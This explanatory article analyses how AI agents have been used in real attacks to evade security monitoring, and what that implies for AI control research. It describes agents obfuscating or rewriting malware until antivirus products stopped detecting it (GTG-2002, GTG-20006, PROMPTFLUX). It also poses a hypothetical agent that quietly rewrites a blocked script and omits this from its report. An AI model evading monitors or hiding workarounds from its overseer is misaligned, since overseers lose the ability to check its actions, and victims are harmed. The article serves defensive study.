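# What real misuse of AI agents shows about evading monitoring

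## What is agentic misuse, and who is watching the agent?

Agentic misuse is the use of an AI agent by a person who intends to do harm with it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Thieves, spies and propagandists have all used agents, and the companies that develop the models have published reports on some of the operations they found. Many of these operations encountered a monitor, which is any system or person that inspects an agent's activity for signs of harm, and some of the people running them then changed their tools, their accounts or their cover story. These reactions interest police and also safety researchers, who worry that agents might hide from the people responsible for them without being told to. Attacks carried out with agents are among the few cases where someone has seriously tried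 to hide an agent's work.

*Sapien* (2026), which proposes a system for policing agents, describes how an agent runs. A user writes a task in plain language, such as "make the bank transfer described in this email." A control program called the harness gives the model this task and the history of everything done so far. The model replies with the next tool call, such as a command to open the email. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the history and starts another round, until the model replies that the task is complete. The full record of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results is called the transcript.

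Each result feeds into an agent's next step, so the agent can change its approach when something fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent, and attributes much of agents' current skill to training that rewards models for finishing multi-step tasks with checkable outcomes. The loop complicates monitoring because an error message from a blocked tool is one more result for the agent to work with, whether the tool failed because of a typo or because a security product stopped it.

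*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) includes limited human oversight in its definition of an agent. The amount of oversight varied a good deal across the operations described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and disrupted these operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Some people used Claude conversationally, as an engineering assistant for writing malware. Others ran groups of agents that broke into several victims' systems in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. In one espionage operation, thirteen agents collected material on a schedule with no human in the loop. Humans were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. More autonomy did not reliably mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious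 break-ins.

### Misuse and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is a human user who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even biases a model has absorbed in training. They treat mistakes as a separate category. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.

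Nobody can look up what a model knew, so a plainer definition of misalignment is more useful for real incidents. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of something its users and developers did not want, with no malicious person directing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend, and lists concealing undesirable actions among the possible results. Propensity is what a model tends to do undirected. A misuse case is primarily evidence of capability, which is what a model can do when somebody directs it to.

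An incident can involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. "Intention" may also refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal or whatever the user would have endorsed, and after an accident it is easy to reconstruct the version that makes the system look misaligned. The objection seems right, so to classify an incident, an investigator needs the instructions the agent was working from as well as a description of the damage.

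### Three monitors

Three kinds of monitor turn up in the cases, and they look at different things.

The AI developer sees who signed up, what they asked for and what the model wrote back. Classifiers do much of the screening. These are automated filters that label requests, outputs or whole sessions as harmful or harmless. Shah and colleagues add signals from inside the model and audits by hand. Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Investigators then work out what the person was doing, attribute the activity where the evidence allows and ban the accounts.

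A developer can notice an operation early. A social media company usually discovers a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see the operator choosing targets and drafting the material. After the campaign goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and depends on open-source research, other platforms' data and public reporting. A developer may also misidentify who is using its model. An attacker who has stolen a customer's API key, the credential that lets the customer's software call the model, appears in the records as that customer. One campaign against European political parties and media ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

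The target's defences are the antivirus programs, network sensors and security staff of the organisation under attack. They have access only to traces on the organisation's own machines, not to the conversation between attacker and model. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives examples of these traces, such as file and process creation, command execution, and the flow and content of network traffic. From such records a defender can establish that a malicious program ran, and can often block the next copy by its signature, a pattern that identifies a known program. The records are much less useful for establishing whether a person or an agent wrote the program.

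The overseer is the person or organisation responsible for an agent's conduct and entitled to check it, such as a company that lets agents work on its own code. An overseer can check an agent by reading its transcript. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses trusted AI systems to review a working agent's reasoning, actions and plans. A prototype has reviewed a million coding tasks, escalating suspicious findings to human reviewers. Most of the flagged events involved no adversarial intent; often the agent had misread its instructions or pursued the user's goal too aggressively. Shah and Flynn expect reading transcripts to become less reliable as models learn to reason without visible text or to recognise when a monitor is present.

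In a misuse case, the attacker is the operator, the person who directs the agent, and takes the overseer's place. The attacker can read the whole transcript and usually doesn't object to what is in it. An agent that deceives an antivirus program on the attacker's orders is hiding nothing from the person in charge of it.

### Hiding in advance and adapting afterwards

Security specialists already have words for most forms of hiding. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017) describes obfuscation as making a file hard to discover or analyse by encrypting, encoding or otherwise obscuring its contents. The word can also apply to text, so obfuscation more generally means changing the form of code or text until a monitor no longer recognises it. Masquerading is making harmful activity look legitimate. The examples in MITRE's *Masquerading* (2017) are mostly files, such as a malicious program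 with the icon of a Word document. With agents, an operator can also disguise the request, for example by presenting a break-in to the model as an authorised security test.

Switching tactics means moving to another method, account, model or target after a block. The ATT&CK catalogue covers this poorly. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team matched all 13,873 observations of malicious activity in one of its reports to ATT&CK categories, but the catalogue had no ID for decisions to change course in real time, even though these decisions helped distinguish the most dangerous actors. Counting techniques alone therefore misses much of what happens after a detection.

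Attackers can also target the monitor itself. In April 2026, MITRE split its Defense Evasion category into Stealth, which covers hiding actions by making them appear normal, and Defense Impairment, which covers direct interference with security tools, such as deleting logs or switching off an antivirus program. The distinction is useful for agents because an agent that rewrites a file and an agent that disables the scanner have done different things, even if the scanner reports nothing in either case.

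For the present question, it matters more whether the attacker concealed the activity in advance or adapted after being detected. Much obfuscation happens before detection. The examples under MITRE's entry are largely malware whose makers routinely encrypted or encoded parts of it. Concealment planned in advance is evidence that the attacker expected a monitor. Adaptation after detection requires a monitor to catch or block something, whoever runs the operation to find out, and the operation to change as a result.

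Reports often don't separate evidence of concealment planned in advance from evidence of a reaction to being banned. Anthropic lists VPNs (services that mask a user's location), foreign phone numbers and rotated accounts among the ways propagandists hid their access to Claude. Using a foreign phone number at sign-up is concealment planned in advance. A rotated account might be too, or it might replace an account that Anthropic banned the day before.

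Some cases combine planning and reaction. One is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic gives GTG numbers, short for "Generative Threat Group", to the groups and people it finds misusing its models. The operation's agents checked whether security products detected its malware. When a product detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the detections stopped. It makes sense to count each rebuild as adaptation, because a particular detection triggered it, and to note separately that the human operator had designed the routine beforehand.

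### Four questions for every case

Four questions bring out what a phrase like "the agent evaded detection" leaves vague:

1. Who learned of the detection?
2. Who decided to change course?
3. Who carried out the change?
4. From whom did they hide it?

Two invented cases show how the answers can differ. In one, a thief plants a spying program on a company's computers and orders an agent to keep it undetected. Three days later the company's antivirus program flags it. The agent discovers this during a routine check, rewrites the program and installs the new version. The thief had decided before the detection that the agent should respond, although the agent chose the particular rewrite. The rewrite is meant to hide the program from the company's defences, while the thief can read about all of it in the transcript. If the thief told the model that this was a security exercise, the thief was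 also trying to deceive the AI developer.

In the other case, a company asks its own agent to move customer records to a new system by evening and does not mention security. The company's antivirus program blocks the agent's transfer script. The agent reads the error, rewrites the script in a form that the antivirus program lets through, moves the records and reports that the job is complete. The agent chose to evade the block and did so without anyone asking it to. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* likewise concludes from a series of real incidents that an agent with a broad enough goal and access to the real world can do damage by exploiting ambiguities in its rules, even with no agenda of its own.

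It is harder to tell whom the company's agent hid the change from. The agent got past the antivirus program, but it may have treated the block as an ordinary fault. If its final report mentions the rewritten script, it hid nothing from its overseer. If the report omits the script but the transcript plainly shows it, the omission misleads a user who reads only the report, but not an overseer who reads the transcript. If the transcript shows that the agent left the episode out because it expected the overseer to object, that would be evidence of deliberate concealment.

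The thief's rewritten file and the company's might look much the same to the antivirus program. The difference is in the instructions, which are recorded in a transcript that the target's defences have no access to.

Real operations can fall between these cases. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group who gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and left the specifics to it, very often without understanding the victims' systems. If such an agent rewrites a blocked tool, it serves the operator's malicious purpose but may have decided on the rewrite itself. Determining who decided requires both the operator's instructions and a record of the steps that followed the block.

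The same questions matter to researchers in AI control, the study of safety measures meant to hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. Shah and colleagues present control as a second line of defence behind training. The organisation treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricts what it can reach and monitors what it does. Ordinary safeguards against misuse do not fill this role because, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, they were not designed to resist deliberate subversion by the AI. Researchers test control measures with a red team, a group that plays the attacker, using stand-in models in simulated environments. These tests can miss whatever their designers failed to think of, while real attackers face monitors they did not build and have money or secrets at stake. Google DeepMind already draws on real attacks indirectly, because its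 list of ways an agent might go rogue builds on ATT&CK, which is based on real-world observations. It is unsettled how far AI agents can be compared with human adversaries. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) holds that misaligned models inside government agencies can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from that of human staff. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*, Kahn (2026) quotes a caution from Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, that "AI is systematically different from humans". One reason Kahn gives is that agents might act far faster and at greater scale than any rogue employee.

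## How good is the public record of misuse?

Most of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI agents comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. Their reports are the best evidence available, because few outsiders see the transcripts. But the companies choose which operations to investigate, which to write up and how much to disclose, so the reports are much better evidence that a kind of misuse has happened than of how often it happens.

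### Who publishes the cases

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and a far longer one in September 2026. OpenAI began reporting in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) updated a January 2025 analysis, and Google issued further editions in February and May 2026. Microsoft's threat intelligence team also publishes reports on individual campaigns.

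Anthropic and OpenAI mostly see what people do with their own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026 edition) draws on Google's records of the Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response arm, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google can therefore learn of an attack from the victim, whichever model the attacker used. This matters because attackers mix tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who use different AI models at different points in their work, so each developer sees only part of the operation.

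Developers find cases through their own monitoring and through outside tips. Anthropic found an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia through its internal detections. It found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began looking into a Cambodian fraud network after a lead from WhatsApp. Such tips can expose operations that a developer's own filters missed.

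The reports omit many details. In its five biology cases, Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries, biological agents and research techniques involved, partly to protect working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm. For most operations, the reports give an investigator's account, not the transcript. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September 2026 report are not typical of misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. The main source for frequencies is a separate study that Anthropic published in June 2026.

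### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The team selected these 832 from a larger number banned that year because it knew enough about each one to classify its activity.

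The team summarised what each account had done, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced the 13,873 observations mentioned earlier, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics (an attacker's broad aims, such as gaining access or stealing data). The main results for individual accounts were as follows.

| Activity for which the account used Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
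|---|---|
| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Obfuscating files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Impairing security tools | about 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate running program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in a network) | 6.5% |

Defence evasion was by far the largest category. Guru and colleagues used a version of ATT&CK from before MITRE split this category, so the 84.4% combines attackers who hid their tools with attackers who disabled a scanner. The separate figures for obfuscation and impairment partly distinguish the two.

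Most of this evasion seems to have been preparation. Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers used Claude to build things such as malicious code before an attack, and much less often to adapt to conditions inside a live network. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, data theft and final damage together made up only 8.7% of all observations, less than defence evasion alone. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) interpret the data the same way in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, and point out that attackers write and obfuscate malware on their own machines, where the target's defences can't observe this work.

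Cardiet and colleagues write for Vectra, which sells tools for detecting intruders already inside a network, so the conclusion suits their employer. They also take the conclusion too far by classing data collection as something attackers do on their own systems, whereas Guru and colleagues describe it as harvesting data from compromised systems. The argument about obfuscation doesn't depend on this error. Impairing a security tool is a less clear case, because it eventually has to happen on the victim's machine, even if the attacker wrote the code weeks earlier.

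The study cannot show how many attackers changed their behaviour after a detection, because an ATT&CK label does not record the order of events. Obfuscation counts the same whether it came before or after a detection. The 84.4% therefore measures concealment among caught accounts, and the share reacting to a detection could be far smaller. The techniques in the table also target the victim's defences, and Guru and colleagues give no separate figure for accounts that tried to hide from Anthropic.

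The 832 accounts may also belong to fewer than 832 people. The study uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but one propagandist in Anthropic's September 2026 report went through 29 accounts. If some hackers did the same, the study may count them more than once.

#### The risk score

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers the person's intent and technical skill, any outside intelligence about them, and their efforts to evade detection.
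- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how the person reached it. Direct access through the API and the coding agent Claude Code score highest, because both allow automation.
- Impact, up to 30 points, covers actual or potential consequences.

Security specialists traditionally multiply such factors, so the total is zero whenever any one of them is zero. As Guru and colleagues explain, an attacker who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero. Adding the factors gives that attacker a score above zero, but the resulting score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

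Some of the scoring is circular. Claude itself graded technical skill from each account's prompts and tool use. When Guru and colleagues removed this component, the ranking of accounts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order). Evasion also earns points, but they don't report repeating the test without it. The score therefore can't be independent evidence that evasive accounts are more dangerous. The highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used evasion at roughly the same rate.

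Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques was a much weaker marker. The median account used 16, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002, the espionage operation behind Anthropic's November 2025 report, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used the same number. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in score to how GTG-1002's operators had agents chain the techniques together.

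The most quoted result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. Attackers may not have become more dangerous that quickly, because the rise could also come from a change in which attackers were caught.

### Who gets caught

If there are 100 crude attackers and 100 careful ones, and a monitor catches 90% of the crude and 10% of the careful, the record will contain 90 crude attackers and 10 careful ones. Someone who knows only the record would conclude that 90% of attackers are crude, when the true figure is half. Of the 100 attackers who escaped, 90 are careful.

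The record would be easy to correct if the detection rates were known, because dividing the number of attackers caught by the detection rate gives the total. For example, 10 careful attackers caught at a rate of 10% would imply 100 careful attackers in all. But measuring the rate requires counting the attackers the monitor missed, and Guru and colleagues don't provide that count. Without it, the same record of 90 crude and 10 careful attackers could come from very different populations of attackers.

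| Crude attackers caught | Careful attackers caught | Population behind the record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 180 crude, 20 careful |
| 90% | 10% | 100 crude, 100 careful |
| 90% | 1% | 100 crude, 1,000 careful |

These rates are invented, but real monitors probably do catch crude attackers more easily. Anthropic observes in its biology cases that people who are openly malicious are often less sophisticated, while more sophisticated people keep each exchange looking plausibly beneficial. The study also requires sufficient detail, and this second filter could favour either crude or sophisticated attackers. A careless attacker may explain everything to the model, but a long, well-organised operation also leaves a lot of material.

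The same doubt affects a finding from Verizon, the telecoms company, which used an earlier version of Anthropic's data in its annual report on data breaches. *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that this version covered 793 attackers up to February 2026, with a median of about 15 techniques. According to theCUBE Research, fewer than 2.5% of the observations in Verizon's analysis involved less common techniques with few earlier malware examples. Attackers may stick to familiar methods, but monitors may also recognise those methods more readily, and Verizon's numbers can't separate the two explanations. Because the numbers come from Anthropic's records, they don't independently confirm Anthropic's own study, even though they agree with it.

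Some attackers never appear in these records. Cardiet and colleagues expect stronger safeguards to push some attackers towards open models, which they can run on their own machines with the guardrails removed and no developer watching. If the most cautious attackers switch first, developers' records will become less representative as monitoring improves.

Selection can also produce a trend where there is none. Suppose the imaginary monitor improves and catches 30% of the careful attackers. The record changes from 10 careful attackers in 100 to 30 in 120, so their share rises from 10% to 25%, although the population of attackers has not changed.

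Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase they report, from 33% to 56%. The first half-year had about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones, and the second had about 1.3 for every one. If the real mix of attackers had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times as good at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a big improvement for six months, but possible for a company that was building new classifiers.

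Guru and colleagues also point to changes in what people asked Claude to do. Its use for finding accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing (sending deceptive messages to gain access) fell by 8.6%. These changes fit a real shift towards live operations, but the data passed through the same filter. The score also depends on what the model can contribute, so a newer and more capable model could raise an account's score even if its user asked for nothing new. Some of the rise is probably real, but its size is not a reliable measure of how fast attackers are changing.

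Comparing several companies' findings might help show how many operations go undetected. If Google and Microsoft, by investigating attacks on victims, kept finding the same operations that Anthropic had already found by monitoring the use of its models, that would suggest that few escape detection. But the companies share tips, which weakens this check, because two reports on one operation may come from a single discovery.

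### The dispute over the November 2025 report

Another objection is that outsiders cannot check the cases. This dispute was sharpest over Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the report on GTG-1002. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, and estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the underlying logs.

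Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) explains that good incident reports include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Other organisations can search their systems for these traces to find out whether the same group attacked them. Anthropic's report contained none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted the report with one from the security company Volexity a month earlier, which also described suspected Chinese hackers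 using language models but included indicators.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack. But she also wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had made things up and how often humans had to step in, CyberScoop reported. Without those answers, it is difficult to judge how much of any adaptation came from the agent rather than from people.

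Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and later co-wrote the study of banned accounts, answered some of this. He told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs but did not want to make them public. He also conceded that the operation was not fully automatic, because people had built the framework that ran the agents, which was the hardest part, and a human reviewed Claude's findings before it went on to the next step. His estimate that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people is more useful than the "80 to 90%" figure, and more modest than that figure might suggest.

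Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A consultant cited in the same article called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic did have something to gain, because reporting that its model is dangerous also advertises how capable the model is. Anthropic also argued that the abilities the attackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing open models.

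Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the events were invented. Anthropic also reported details that a pure advertisement would have left out: only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude often overstated its findings or fabricated data, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. These admissions make the basic story more credible, but they do little to support the estimate of 80 to 90%, which depends on how Anthropic counted the work.

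Other doubts concerned the attackers. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, said he could not believe that attackers get results from these models that nobody else can. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice them. She suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted to be seen. This is speculation, but if she is right, the best-known case of agentic espionage is a poor example of how attackers behave when they want to stay hidden.

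### What later publications answered

Anthropic's study of banned accounts later filled some of the gaps with more technical detail on GTG-1002. For example, the agents exploited a flaw in a public-facing web server to reach internal cloud systems, and they collected private login keys and access tokens. MITRE now lists the operation in its catalogue as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, but the entry cites Anthropic's own report as its source, so it adds no new evidence that the events took place.

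The September 2026 report goes further. For many of its cyber and propaganda cases, Anthropic published indicators such as internet addresses, domains and malware names, so other organisations can look for the same traces. Outsiders have also confirmed parts of some cases. All Eyes on Wagner independently identified the people behind the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In July 2026, Microsoft described the method that the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi.

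This kind of corroboration is better evidence that the attacks happened than of what the agents did in them. An address or a malware sample can confirm that someone attacked a hotel's guests, but not that agents rebuilt the group's malware each time a security product detected it. Readers still depend on Anthropic's account of its own logs for the rebuilding, which is the part of the case most relevant to evading monitors.

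In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who objected that Anthropic's new report again made claims nobody could verify. Combs also mentions wider accusations that AI companies spread panic to show off their models. The objection about unverifiable claims is fair for the biology cases, where Anthropic withheld almost everything an outsider would need to check them, but unfair to the report as a whole, given the published indicators.

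Part of the problem is that there is no agreed standard for what a security report on an AI agent should contain. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, found none. The paper covers attacks against agents, such as hidden instructions in a document that an agent reads, but much of what it recommends recording would be just as useful in misuse cases. This includes the message history and execution logs, the tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to memory, how it delegated work to other agents and how much autonomy it actually had. With such a record, an investigator could often tell whether a person or an agent responded to a block.

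Publishing all of it would carry risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that incident reports can leak sensitive data and that attackers may target the reporting systems themselves. In a misuse case, the logs may also contain victims' stolen files and working attack code. Giving outside investigators confidential access would avoid most of these problems and let them check, independently of the developer, who did the adapting.

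## What happens when security software catches an agent's tools?

Antivirus programs catch many tools by recognising them, so an attacker whose tool is caught can try rewriting it to look different. Attackers did this long before language models existed. AI agents can now do the rewriting, and in at least one operation they also noticed that tools were being detected and started rewriting them in response.

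### The extortion campaign of 2025

An extortionist whom Anthropic labels GTG-2002 used the coding agent Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the networks and analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

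One of the tools was Chisel, a freely available program that carries network traffic through a tunnel, which can let an intruder reach machines behind a firewall. Windows Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, can detect it. Anthropic describes the attempts to get past Defender in this order:

1. Claude Code made obfuscated versions of Chisel.
2. It wrote a completely new program for relaying traffic, which used none of Chisel's code libraries.
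3. When the first attempts at evasion failed, it supplied further methods, such as encrypting the text inside a program, adding code that hinders analysis and giving files misleading names.
4. The operator had it disguise malicious programs as Microsoft's own software-development tools and add fallbacks in case the main method failed.

Only the third step is clearly a reaction to failure. The new program may have been a response to Defender catching the obfuscated Chisel, or the operator may have wanted both from the start. The fallbacks are concealment planned in advance.

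The new program is a bigger change than the obfuscation. An antivirus company that gets past the obfuscation can still recognise Chisel, but it has no earlier copies of a newly written program to match. Writing a new program used to take a skilled programmer some time, which gave attackers a reason to disguise an existing tool instead, and an agent largely removes that reason.

Anthropic does not say who noticed the failures. The agent may have read an error message, or the operator may have reported the problem and asked for something better. But the operator made the decision to evade detection. Claude Code worked from a file of standing instructions, and the simulated version that Anthropic published requires evasion and emphasises stealth. The file also contained a cover story for the model. Anthropic later wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". GTG-2002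 is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep producing new evasive tools for someone who wants them, but poor evidence that it would do so unprompted. Anthropic does not report how many of the later versions got past Defender, although the operator did steal data from a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers.

### A loop of test, change and retest

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 handed much more of this work to agents. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. These included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group was especially interested in military drones, and it copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's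 vision system. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used the access to offer guests malware.

The group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, until the detections stopped. The finished version then went onto disposable servers for victims' machines to download.

The loop suits agents because a scanner gives a clear result. An agent fixing ordinary software runs a test, reads the failure, changes the code and runs the test again. Here, the failure is an alert from a security product. But a pass only means that the products the group checked did not flag the file at that moment. It might still be detected by a product the group had not checked, or by one that watches what the program does over several days on a victim's machine.

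Anthropic does not say how long the loop ran or how many rebuilds there were. Microsoft (2026), which calls the hotel attacks CaptiveCrunch and the group behind them Storm-2945, traces the group's AI-supported operations back to February 2026 and the hotel attacks to early May. It described the intrusions as ongoing on 31 July. If the loop was part of these operations from the start, it ran for about half a year, but it could also have been added late and run for a few weeks.

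According to Anthropic, the human mainly refined the workflows' "skills", the saved instructions that Claude Code follows for a particular kind of task. A human also made each targeting decision. It is less clear how much a person was involved in any one rebuild. In one passage, Anthropic says the agents modified and rebuilt the malware autonomously. In another, it says "the actor used Claude" to identify, modify and redeploy the flagged files, which could mean that a person started each round. Most likely, a person designed the loop and repaired it when necessary, while agents ran the rounds.

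Microsoft's findings give this account some support from outside Anthropic's logs. Its analysts watched the group rapidly revise its main spying program, which Microsoft calls CornFlake. They also examined a password stealer, ChocoShell, whose code still contained full explanatory comments. Some of these named specific Microsoft detection signatures and explained each evasive choice. Microsoft thinks the author may have used AI to write the code. The comments show that the code was written to evade specific detections, but not whether an agent or a person had discovered those detections. Microsoft worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, so its account is not fully independent.

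Besides rebuilding its tools, the group had its password stealers freeze security updates on the victim's machine. Rebuilding gets a file past the antivirus program's current signatures, and freezing updates keeps the program from receiving a new signature for that file, even after Microsoft has written one.

### Malware that rewrites itself

In both operations, the rewriting happened on the attackers' side. Some malware developers have tried to build it into the malware itself, so that a program already on a victim's machine requests a new version of its own code from a language model.

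Google Threat Intelligence Group found the best-known example, PROMPTFLUX, in June 2025. The program was designed to prompt Google's Gemini model for code that antivirus software would not recognise. One variant was supposed to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour. The prompt required each new version to keep the rewriting function so that it could produce the next.

When Google found PROMPTFLUX, the malware could not compromise a device or a network. Its developer had switched off the function that replaced its old code with new code and had limited the number of calls to Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

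Even a finished PROMPTFLUX would have had two weaknesses that GTG-20006's loop does not share. Google describes no step in which the program checked whether antivirus software recognised the new version, so an hourly rewrite could just as well have made the program easier to detect as harder. It also depended on a Gemini access key stored in its own code, so every copy using that key would stop changing once Google cancelled it.

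Other malware that calls a language model does something different:

| Malware | What the language model does | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental, with self-updating switched off |
| HONESTCUE | Writes the code for a second stage, which downloads and runs another program | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system information | Russian military hackers used it against Ukraine |

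HONESTCUE comes closest to self-rewriting. The code it receives from Gemini runs in memory and leaves no file on the disk for a scanner to inspect. Google Threat Intelligence Group noticed that a single user had submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus products. That user may have been testing which products would flag them, a manual version of GTG-20006's loop.

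PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google saw querying a language model in a live operation, but the model did not rewrite the program. Later samples had added obfuscation, which Google attributes to continued development.

Attackers have had more success in practice using AI to disguise malware before they send it. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined two programs used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that were padded with harmless code from a language model. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. CANFAIL contained comments from the model that identified which blocks of code did nothing. Such padding may make malware harder for a scanner to detect, but analysts can also search for these unusual patterns.

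In May 2026, Google still called AI-aided obfuscation "often experimental". In November, it declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", as Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. But the systems Matthews describes are frameworks that attackers use to find and exploit weaknesses, not programs that rewrite themselves on a victim's machine. So far, the rewriting that matters happens on the attacker's own machines, where an agent can test the result.

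### What a rebuilt file leaves unchanged

Rebuilding a program changes what it looks like, but a spy still needs the new version to steal the passwords and send them somewhere. How much a rebuild helps therefore depends on whether the defender checks what the program looks like or what it does.

| What the defender looks for | Does rebuilding the file escape it? | Example from the hotel attacks |
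|---|---|---|
| The exact fingerprint of a known file | Yes, after any change at all | Microsoft published one fingerprint each for CornFlake and ChocoShell |
| A pattern shared by related files | Often, if the rebuild changes that part | ChocoShell's comments named the signatures to avoid |
| What a program does when it runs | Only if the rebuild also changes the behaviour | Switching off a scanner, reading stored passwords |
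| Network traffic | Only if the servers or the form of the traffic change too | Microsoft listed ten domains and server addresses |
| Use of a stolen account | No, and there may be no malicious file at all | Unusual sign-ins to Microsoft 365 |

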